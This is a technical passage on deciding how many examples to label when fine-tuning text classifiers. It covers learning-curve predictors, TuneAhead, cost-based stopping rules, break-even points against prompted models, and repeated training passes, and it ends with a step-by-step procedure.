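| Target accuracy | Scaled score | Examples if the area is 0.505 | Examples if the area is 0.419 | Examples if the area is 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.5 | 70 | 175 | 410 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 880 | 1,410 | 2,040 |
| 85% | 0.9 | 2,100 | 2,680 | 3,230 |
| 87.5% | 0.95 | 3,240 | 3,670 | 4,030 |

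The estimates for high targets look more certain only because every curve of this form has to reach the ceiling at exactly 5,000 examples. This makes the formula overestimate how many examples are needed for tasks that the model learns early. On temporal sequences, for example, Llama reached its ceiling by 50 examples, but even with the measured area the formula gives 57 examples for 80% of the gain, about 400 for 90% and about 1,300 for 95%.

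### How accurate the predictions are

Je and Raffel tested the method by leaving out one task at a time, fitting the regression on the other 29 and predicting the area of the missing one. The rank correlation between median similarity and measured area was 0.675. The predicted areas were off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.391 for a baseline that assumes no improvement until the model has all 5,000 examples.

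That baseline is easy to beat. The 30 measured areas average 0.42, and predicting each one from the average of the other 29 gives an error of about 0.128. The predictor removes about a third of the error of this simple guess. The other measures tested did little or no better than the guess, with errors of 0.130 for gradient size, 0.133 for the model's average confidence, and 0.124 for gradient similarity on randomly chosen examples.

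The method's average error rises quickly with fewer labels, from 0.103 with 16 examples to 0.111 with 8 and 0.121 with 4. Sampling from the 30% of texts with the lowest confidence, instead of the lowest 10%, raised the error only to 0.095, so a rough ranking of the pool by confidence is enough.

The regression also predicts poorly for the hardest tasks. A median similarity of zero corresponds to an area of 0.310, and seven of the 30 tasks had smaller areas. The method can predict an area that small only if the task's gradients mostly conflict. Otherwise it predicts too large an area and too few examples.

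Je and Raffel then reused the Llama regression on ten further tasks, and the average error rose to 0.109. Two were mixtures of the original tasks, so they were not entirely new. Four required the model to write its answers freely, and one of these was far from the regression line. They suggest that scoring by F1 instead of accuracy may have contributed.

### What the predictor saves

Je and Raffel compared the predictor with two simpler ways of choosing how much to label. In staged labelling, the team starts with 50 examples and moves to the next size (100, 200, 500 and so on) until the model reaches the target. The other simple strategy is to label all 5,000 examples at once. With the predictor, the team labels the predicted number and continues in stages if the model falls short. The table shows the average number of surplus labels and extra training runs for each strategy. The last column,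 calculated from the others, shows how much a run must cost, measured in labels, for the predictor to be the cheapest of the three.

| Target (share of human level) | Staged labelling | Labelling everything | Predictor | Predictor is cheapest if a run costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 runs | 3,860 labels | 219 labels, 1 run | 110 to 3,640 labels |
| 80% | 4 runs | 3,209 labels | 748 labels, 1 run | 250 to 2,460 labels |
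| 90% | 5 runs | 2,602 labels | 701 labels, 1 run | 175 to 1,900 labels |
| 95% | 5 runs | 1,699 labels | 1,115 labels, 1 run | 280 to 580 labels |

If a label costs 10 cents, the predictor is the cheapest strategy at the 95% target only when a run costs between $28 and $58. The computing for a short run on a model of this size often costs less than $28, which favours staged labelling. However, Je and Raffel also count human oversight in the cost of a run, and a team that has to rehire annotators for every stage may find extra runs much more expensive.

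A fixed rule would have done better than the predictor at the 95% target. Labelling everything left an average surplus of 1,699 labels, so the tasks needed about 3,300 examples on average. No task can have a surplus above 4,950, so at least 34% of the tasks must have needed 2,500 examples or fewer. A rule that started every task at 2,500 labels and went on to 5,000 only where necessary would therefore have wasted at most about 840 labels per task, with at most one extra run. At the 70% target, the same rule would have wasted at least 1,360 labels, compared with the predictor's 219. The predictor is therefore most useful for modest targets, where the number of examples needed varies most between tasks.

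### Where the predictor fails

**The regression has to be refitted for each new model.** The constants are 0.357 and 0.797 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.310 and 0.545 for Llama. Using Mistral's constants in the worked example would lower the estimate from about 1,400 examples to about 820. Fitting the constants requires complete learning curves on a range of tasks, and repeating the original experiment would take 210 runs (30 tasks at seven sizes). Je and Raffel suggest that people share the constants, since they only have to be fitted once per model. The three models they tested all date from 2024, and the correlation was weaker for the other two than for Llama (about 0.5 for Mistral).

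**The ceiling has to be right.** The method assumes the model will reach roughly human accuracy within 5,000 examples, so it estimates that any target up to that ceiling needs 5,000 examples or fewer, even if the model can't reach it. On MMLU, even with the measured area (0.382), the formula estimates that 77% accuracy takes about 1,670 examples, but Llama never got past 65% with up to 5,000. Je and Raffel report larger errors in the predicted number of examples for tasks like MMLU.

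**Similar gradients may partly reflect the answer format.** If a model knows the answers but gives them in the wrong form, most examples will push it towards the same form. In Je and Raffel's experiments, the average similarity fell from 0.210 before fine-tuning to 0.108 after 50 examples, and only to 0.095 after 500. They take the fall as a sign that the model has less left to learn. The model quickly learning the expected format could also explain it, though they did not test this. A clearer prompt might lower the similarity, so the experimenter should use the same prompt for the prediction and for fine-tuning.

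The 32 labelled examples are also the hardest for the model, so they make a poor test set. They can go into the training set, but a pilot curve should start from a random sample.

### TuneAhead predicts the score of a planned run

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) address a different decision, which is whether a fine-tuning run is worth the computing time once the data exists. Their system of the same name takes a labelled dataset and training settings and predicts the score that the full run would reach. Fourteen of its 24 features describe the dataset, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how predictable the texts are to the pretrained model. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps and include how fast the loss falls and how much it fluctuates.

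A set of decision trees uses these features to predict the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over three seeds. To train the trees, Luo and colleagues carried out more than 1,300 full LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using variants of public instruction datasets with 500 to 25,000 examples and up to 20% wrong labels.

On 370 held-out runs, the typical error was 1.47 points, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points of the true score. The error rose to 3.50 without the probe and to 3.38 with only the probe. Extending the probe's loss curve in a straight line gave an error of 7.43. Doubling the probe to 200 steps barely improved the predictions. The features and the probe together took less than 5% of the compute of a full run.

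The results were weaker on two other models, for which the predictor had fewer runs to learn from.

| Model | Full runs in the collection | Typical error | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Over 1,300 | 1.47 points | 95% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 450 | 3.75 points | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 400 | 5.02 points | 73% |

Errors may be larger on a new project, because Luo and colleagues split the runs at random, so the predictor probably saw variants of the same source datasets in both training and testing. The paper is also inconsistent. It lists learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00003 for the experiments but breaks down the results for 0.0002 and 0.0003, and it gives the error on a summarisation task as both 2.67 and 1.67 points.

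TuneAhead is most convincing as a filter for bad runs. With a threshold of 55% accuracy, it would have sent 36% of the test runs to full training, saving 58% of the computing and keeping 94.5% of the runs that passed. Filtering was much harder with a threshold of 70%, because only 2.9% of the runs passed it. Based on the reported rates, fewer than three in ten of the runs that TuneAhead selected at that threshold would have passed.

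It can also suggest why a run is likely to fail. For one run with a predicted score of 21%, the main warning signs were an unstable loss, many near-duplicates and many unusual examples. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser settings and cleaned the data, and the actual score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. They made the changes together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

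The value of a probe depends on the task. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, model the uncertainty about a run's final score after c probe steps as

uncertainty(c) = floor + K × c^(−α)

Here the floor is the uncertainty that no probe can remove, K sets how much a probe can remove, and α sets how fast the uncertainty falls as the probe gets longer. The paper measured the spread of outcomes over 1,500 runs at each probe length. On sentiment tasks such as SST, the uncertainty fell almost immediately, so a longer probe added little. On GSM8K it fell slowly, and a short probe gave unreliable predictions. On tasks with very noisy labels the floor was high, and no probe length helped much. The spread between runs is only a proxy for the error of a real predictor, and the paper notes that a task may behave differently with another model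 or other training settings.

TuneAhead does not estimate how many examples to label. Most of its features come from the labelled dataset, so the labels have to exist first. An experimenter could increase the size feature and predict again, but the larger dataset's loss curve and share of duplicates would be unknown, and Luo and colleagues did not test this use. Its prediction errors are also too large to detect gains on the flat part of a learning curve, where doubling the data may add less than a point.

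### When to use either one instead of a pilot curve

The gradient method makes sense before a pilot is possible, when a team has unlabelled texts, a few dozen labels and a model with a published regression. It can help the team rank candidate tasks by how much labelling they are likely to need, choose the size of the first batch, and decide how large a pilot has to be. For example, if the predicted area is close to 0.31, accuracy may rise late, and a pilot that stops at 200 examples could miss the rise.

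With 200 to 400 randomly sampled labelled examples, a pilot is usually the better guide, because it measures the actual model on the actual task and needs no assumption about human accuracy. The pilot's interval will often be wider than the range in the worked example, but that range is narrow partly because the method fixes the shape of the curve and its end at 5,000 examples. If the two estimates differ widely, the team can label the smaller number first and measure again.

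TuneAhead is worth building for an organisation that fine-tunes the same model hundreds of times and wants to cancel bad runs early. For a team with one dataset, the runs needed to train the predictor would use far more compute than it could save. The team can instead train on the data it has, which also adds a point to its learning curve.

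## Deciding how many examples to label

A team can use a learning curve to estimate how much additional labels would improve the model, but it still has to decide when to stop labeling. It can stop when the model reaches a required score, when the next batch of labels would cost more than the improvement is worth, or when the model beats the team's alternative, usually a general model with a prompt.

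A required score is a suitable target when something outside the project sets it, such as a contract or the accuracy of the staff who do the work now. Weighing labeling cost against value works when every mistake costs about the same and the team can estimate that cost. Aiming to beat the alternative suits a team that already has a working prompted model and is deciding whether fine-tuning is worthwhile.

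### Reaching a required score

In the running example, error(n) = 0.08 + 1.2 × n^(−0.5), reaching 89% accuracy takes 1,600 labeled examples. But the team can only estimate accuracy from a test set. On 500 test examples, a model whose true accuracy is 88% has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 89% or more. A team that tests after every batch and stops at the first pass gets several such chances, so it will tend to stop too early.

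A safer rule is to require the lower end of a confidence interval to reach the target. With a one-sided 95% interval, the model then has to score about 91.1% on 500 test examples, or 89.7% on 5,000. The running example's curve is nearly flat at this height, so a true accuracy of 91.1% takes about 18,000 training examples, while 89.7% takes about 2,800. A team that has to prove it met a target may therefore save money by labelling more test examples.

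The inbox experiment in *Train After You Measure* had this problem. It set three points in advance as the smallest improvement worth having, but its test set of only 135 emails gave a 95% confidence interval about 15 points wide. Measuring an accuracy near 75% to within three points takes about 800 test emails, more than the 587 the experiment had for training.

### Labelling until the next batch no longer pays

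Suppose each label costs p dollars and each percentage point of accuracy is worth V dollars. Under the inverse power law, one more example at size n lowers the error by about b × c × n^(−c−1). The team should keep labelling until the value of that gain falls to the price of a label:

100 × V × b × c × n^(−c−1) = p

n = (100 × V × b × c / p)^(1/(1 + c))

The factor of 100 converts a fraction into percentage points. In the running example, the gain per example is 0.6 × n^(−1.5). If each label costs $1 and a percentage point of accuracy is worth $100, the best n is about 330, which would give 85.4% accuracy. If a point is worth $1,000, the best n is about 1,530, which would give 88.9%.

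The yearly value of one percentage point of accuracy is one percent of the texts classified that year times the cost of a mistake. If a misrouted email wastes $1 of staff time, a point is worth $100 a year to a team that handles 10,000 emails a year and $1,000 to one that handles 100,000.

Teams buy labels in batches, so the table applies the same rule to successive doublings.

| Training examples | Gain in accuracy | Value at $100 a point | Value at $1,000 a point | Cost of the new labels |
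|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 3.5 points | $350 | $3,510 | $100 |
| 200 to 400 | 2.5 points | $250 | $2,490 | $200 |
| 400 to 800 | 1.8 points | $180 | $1,760 | $400 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 1.2 points | $120 | $1,240 | $800 |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 0.9 points | $90 | $880 | $1,600 |

The team should stop at 400 examples if a point of accuracy is worth $100 and at 1,600 if it is worth $1,000. If each batch also has fixed costs, the team should stop earlier. For example, if training runs and rehiring annotators add $500 per batch, going from 800 to 1,600 examples costs $1,300, which is more than the added accuracy is worth even at $1,000 a point.

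Noise in the pilot affects this calculation much less than it affects the number of examples needed to reach a required score. In the earlier pilot, with sizes of 100 and 400, a one-point error in the second measurement changed the number needed for 89% accuracy to 780 or 10,000. The same errors change the best n at $1,000 a point only to 1,700 or 1,360. Changing the assumed exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 moves the best n from about 2,120 to 1,190, whereas the number needed for 89% went from 1,080 to 4,600. The number needed for a required score depends on the gap between that score and the fitted floor, which is hard to estimate, while the marginal gain does not depend on the floor.

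Missing the best n by a factor of two also costs fairly little. At $1,000 a point, labelling half the best number of examples leaves the team about $500 worse off, and labelling twice that number leaves it about $630 worse off.

V is usually the least certain input. Multiplying V by ten multiplies the best n by 4.6, and many teams could not say which of two values of V ten times apart is right. A single V also treats all mistakes alike. In the inbox experiment, a logistic regression (a simple classifier based on counts of words and character sequences) never predicted "offer" or "spam", the two rarest types of email. That hardly affected its accuracy, because the two types made up only 15 of the 587 training emails. If a missed offer costs much more than a misfiled newsletter, the team should set a separate cost for errors in each class.

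The rule also assumes diminishing returns. On a task where accuracy rises late, following it could lead a team to stop just before the curve starts to climb, so a team whose curve starts flat should try one much larger training set before giving up.

### The break-even point with a prompted model

The best-known break-even figures come from Pecher and colleagues, whose design, described above, used 100 fine-tuning runs per setting. On average across all the models they tested, small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples to match or beat general models. The table compares the best fine-tuned model with the best general model on each task, where the general model had either a prompt alone or a prompt with labelled examples. "With spread" refers to a stricter test.

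| Task | Classes | Against a prompt: on average | With spread | Against a prompt with examples: on average | With spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS (request to an assistant) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Never |
| AG News (news topic) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| DBPedia (encyclopaedia topic) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
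| CoLA | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | Never |
| SST | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | Never |

Fine-tuning needed 30 to 40 examples to break even with a prompt alone on four tasks and 350 or more on the other four, so the median of 195 is not close to the break-even point of any task.

To pass the stricter test, the fine-tuned model's average score minus one standard deviation must be above the general model's average plus one standard deviation. Suppose the fine-tuned model averages 85 with a standard deviation of 2, and the general model averages 83 with a standard deviation of 1. The fine-tuned model fails the test, because 85 − 2 = 83 is below 83 + 1 = 84. If the scores follow bell curves and vary independently, a fine-tuned model that just passes will outscore the general model in 84% to 92% of comparisons between single runs.

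Pecher and colleagues report that the stricter test typically raises the number of examples needed by 100 to 200%. Against a prompt alone, the increase was smaller, averaging about 60% and ranging from 0 to 157%. Against a prompt with examples, fine-tuning never passed on three of the eight tasks, even with all the training data. One of these was SNIPS, where fine-tuning was ahead on average from 50 examples but still failed the test with all 15,000. The scores of prompts with examples varied a lot, mostly because the experiment chose the examples at random. A team that picks good examples and keeps them would see less variation, which would make the test easier for fine-tuning to pass, but the prompt would probably also score higher.

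### Break-even points with newer models

The general models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest was probably GPT-4o mini, and the others included Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and Mistral 7B. Pecher and colleagues chose them partly because they needed about as much computing as fine-tuning, and used one prompt, developed on Mistral, for all of them. A better general model raises the score that fine-tuning has to beat, so these break-even points are probably too low for a team that can use a current model.

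Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, repeated the comparison with Jev, a hosted model released in September 2026. Jev needs no task-specific training. The user supplies a text and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, and used QLoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They counted a fine-tuned model as overtaking Jev at the smallest training-set size where the 95% interval for its lead was entirely above zero.

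| Task | Classes | Jev's score | DeBERTa overtakes at | Qwen overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate and offensive speech) | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (sentiment of financial news) | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (request to a home assistant) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (request to an assistant) | 150 | 97.8 | Never, with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

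TREC is in both tables, and its break-even point rose from 30 examples to more than 1,000. Part of the difference comes from the stricter definition, but even DeBERTa's average score did not pass Jev's until about 765 examples. The two experiments also used different fine-tuned models and different prompts, so a better general model may not account for all of the change.

The two studies also found opposite effects of the number of classes. Pecher and colleagues found that tasks with two classes needed far more examples than those with several, whereas Iqbal and colleagues found the earliest break-even points on tasks with three classes. The general model's own score explains both patterns better than the number of classes does. In Pecher and colleagues' study, some general models did badly on tasks with several classes, including Flan-T5, which scored 42.5% on SNIPS with a prompt alone.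 Jev, by contrast, is nearly perfect on CLINC150 and poor on HateXplain.

Two details of the newer experiment affect how far its results apply to real systems. On HWU64 and CLINC150, every system chose among about 20 options from the correct group of requests, whereas a real system would have to find the group first. The main results also used a separate set of 498 to 2,994 labelled examples to choose settings, and the break-even points don't count those examples. When Iqbal and colleagues used a fifth of each budget to choose settings instead, the DeBERTa results stayed in the same ranges, but Qwen only drew level with Jev on CLINC150.

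Jev is a specialised product, and Iqbal and colleagues did not test the strongest general models. A team that can use one of those models has to find its own break-even point by scoring the model on the team's test set and comparing the result with the team's fine-tuning learning curve.

The kind of label seems to matter as much as the model's age. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, while fine-tuned models beat most prompted models on genre and topic, where the labels followed specific guidelines. HateXplain fits this pattern, since people draw the line between offensive and hateful speech in different places. A general model can tell positive from negative without instructions, but it can't apply one organisation's rules unless someone writes them down. Putting the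 labelling guidelines in the prompt takes little work, so it is worth trying before labelling hundreds of examples.

### Simpler alternatives and running costs

Besides a general model, logistic regression is worth testing as an alternative to fine-tuning. In *Train After You Measure*, it reached 68% on message type with 50 labels and 73% with all 587. With all the labels, the fine-tuned models, with 0.8 and 4 billion weights, scored 0.7 and 3.3 points higher, a difference of one and about four emails out of 135. On three yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email needs a reply, logistic regression was ahead at every training-set size. It answered in 0.7 milliseconds, against 306 and 1,681 for the fine-tuned models. The larger fine-tuned model was better at recognising the rare classes.

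This does not mean that logistic regression matches prompted models in general. In the comparison with Jev, a similar classifier overtook Jev on only one of five tasks, hate speech, at between 500 and 1,000 labels. But logistic regression takes minutes to train, and an expensive model that can't beat it isn't worth deploying.

Running costs can justify fine-tuning even without a gain in accuracy. If a prompted model costs $500 more per million texts than an equally accurate fine-tuned model, labeling 500 examples at $1 each pays for itself after a million texts. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tasks. The fine-tuned models scored about as well or better, with cost and latency one to two orders of magnitude lower. They were trained on 25,000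 to 560,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't help find the smallest training set at which fine-tuning breaks even.

### Spending the budget on something else

Some ways to raise accuracy need no labels, and the choice of model can matter more than thousands of examples. On CLINC150 with 100 labels, the fine-tuned Qwen was 2.6 points below Jev and DeBERTa was 76.3 points below. Qwen could already read the options, while DeBERTa had to learn each class from its examples, and 50 of the 150 classes had none.

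The training recipe also affected the score a lot. With 1,000 labels, DeBERTa scored 51.5 on CLINC150 under the original schedule and 77.4 when Iqbal and colleagues trained it until its score on held-out examples stopped improving. They changed the schedule and the method of choosing settings at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* reports that the lowest loss BERT-family search models could reach fell with the number of examples to the power −0.21 and with the number of weights to the power −0.16. Doubling the examples therefore cuts the loss by about 14%. Making the model about 2.5 times as large has the same effect and needs no new labels. Per unit of computation, enlarging the model was about 1.46 times as efficient as adding data. None of these models was larger than BERT-base, and the results concern loss, so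 the exact ratios may not hold for a modern classifier.

### Repeated passes or fresh examples

Extra passes over the same examples require more computing but no new labels. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested how far repetition can replace new data when a model learns to solve hard problems through long written reasoning. Every run in the main comparison took 51,200 steps with one example per step. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but 17% after a single pass over 51,200.

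Much of the gain came from the models finishing more of their answers, since unfinished answers count as wrong. The starting models had no instruction training, and Olmo3 finished 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch, against 89% after 32. On the science questions, with the number of steps held equal, accuracy among finished answers was 43% after one epoch, 46% after four and 41% after 16. This comparison is imperfect because the few answers finished after one epoch may have been to easier questions. Training on reasoning that led to wrong answers also worked about as well as training on correct reasoning, which again suggests that the examples mostly taught the model how to lay out and end a solution.

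Once the model had made enough passes over the training data, adding new examples still helped if a strong model had written them. With 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 of these mathematics examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. When a much weaker model had written the examples, accuracy stayed at about 21%.

The epoch study by O'Neill and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. As described earlier, fresh examples gave a lower validation loss than repeated passes in all 12 comparisons, and going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered it in all 18 further comparisons. Four epochs never gave a lower validation loss than the best shorter run. Extra passes also made the models worse at following general instructions. On a test scored from 0 to 1, their scores fell between one and four epochs in ten of 12 cases, by an average of 0.15.

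The results of the two experiments differ less than their conclusions. In both, validation loss rose with extra passes over the data, but the answers did not get worse. Accuracy rose in the reasoning experiment, and the judged quality of the customer tasks held steady or rose through eight epochs. O'Neill and colleagues prefer fresh data mainly because of the loss and the harm to instruction-following, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues base their conclusion on accuracy.

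The starting models also differed. O'Neill and colleagues began with models that already followed instructions well (the one with eight billion weights scored 0.78), so repeating examples could teach them little and might damage skills they already had. Kopiczko and colleagues began with models that had barely learned to answer questions. They checked for forgetting on MMLU and found that many epochs on 200 examples did less harm than the same number of steps on more data. However, MMLU doesn't test whether a model still follows instructions.

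With a fixed set of labels, it makes sense to try more passes over the data before paying for more examples. Task accuracy is a better guide than validation loss, which may rise while accuracy improves. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the gains stopped once a model could predict nearly every word of its training answers. After that point Qwen3-4B got worse, falling from 29% after eight epochs to 12% after 128. If the model must also do other tasks, the team should test those too, because in the customer experiments training on one task lowered the scores on the others by 0.05 to 0.44.

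### A decision procedure

1. Label a random test set first. Around 800 examples will measure an accuracy near 75% to within three points.
2. Score a prompted general model, with the labelling guidelines in the prompt, and train a logistic regression as soon as there are 50 labels. If either is good enough, stop there.
3. Choose a stopping rule and write down its number before fine-tuning anything. It will be a required score, a value per point, or the score of the best alternative.
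4. Label 200 to 400 random examples and train several runs at a few sizes. Rule out training failures, then try more passes and a larger model. Check how many examples each class has. *Train After You Measure* recommends at least 15, and at the rate offers arrived in that inbox, 15 of them would take about 1,260 random emails.
5. Estimate what doubling the data would add and compare it with the cost. If it pays, label that batch, measure the result and repeat.
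6. Before stopping, check the spread. The average score minus one standard deviation should still meet the target or beat the alternative. If a few runs fall far below the rest, a steadier training recipe will probably help more than extra labels.
7. Test the model on data unlike the training set, such as texts from another source or a later month, and with different class frequencies. When Iqbal and colleagues changed only the class frequencies, the error rate on the texts where a system was most confident rose by at most 2.3 points on average, but by up to 35 points in single cases. If accuracy drops on the new data, take the next batch of labels from there.
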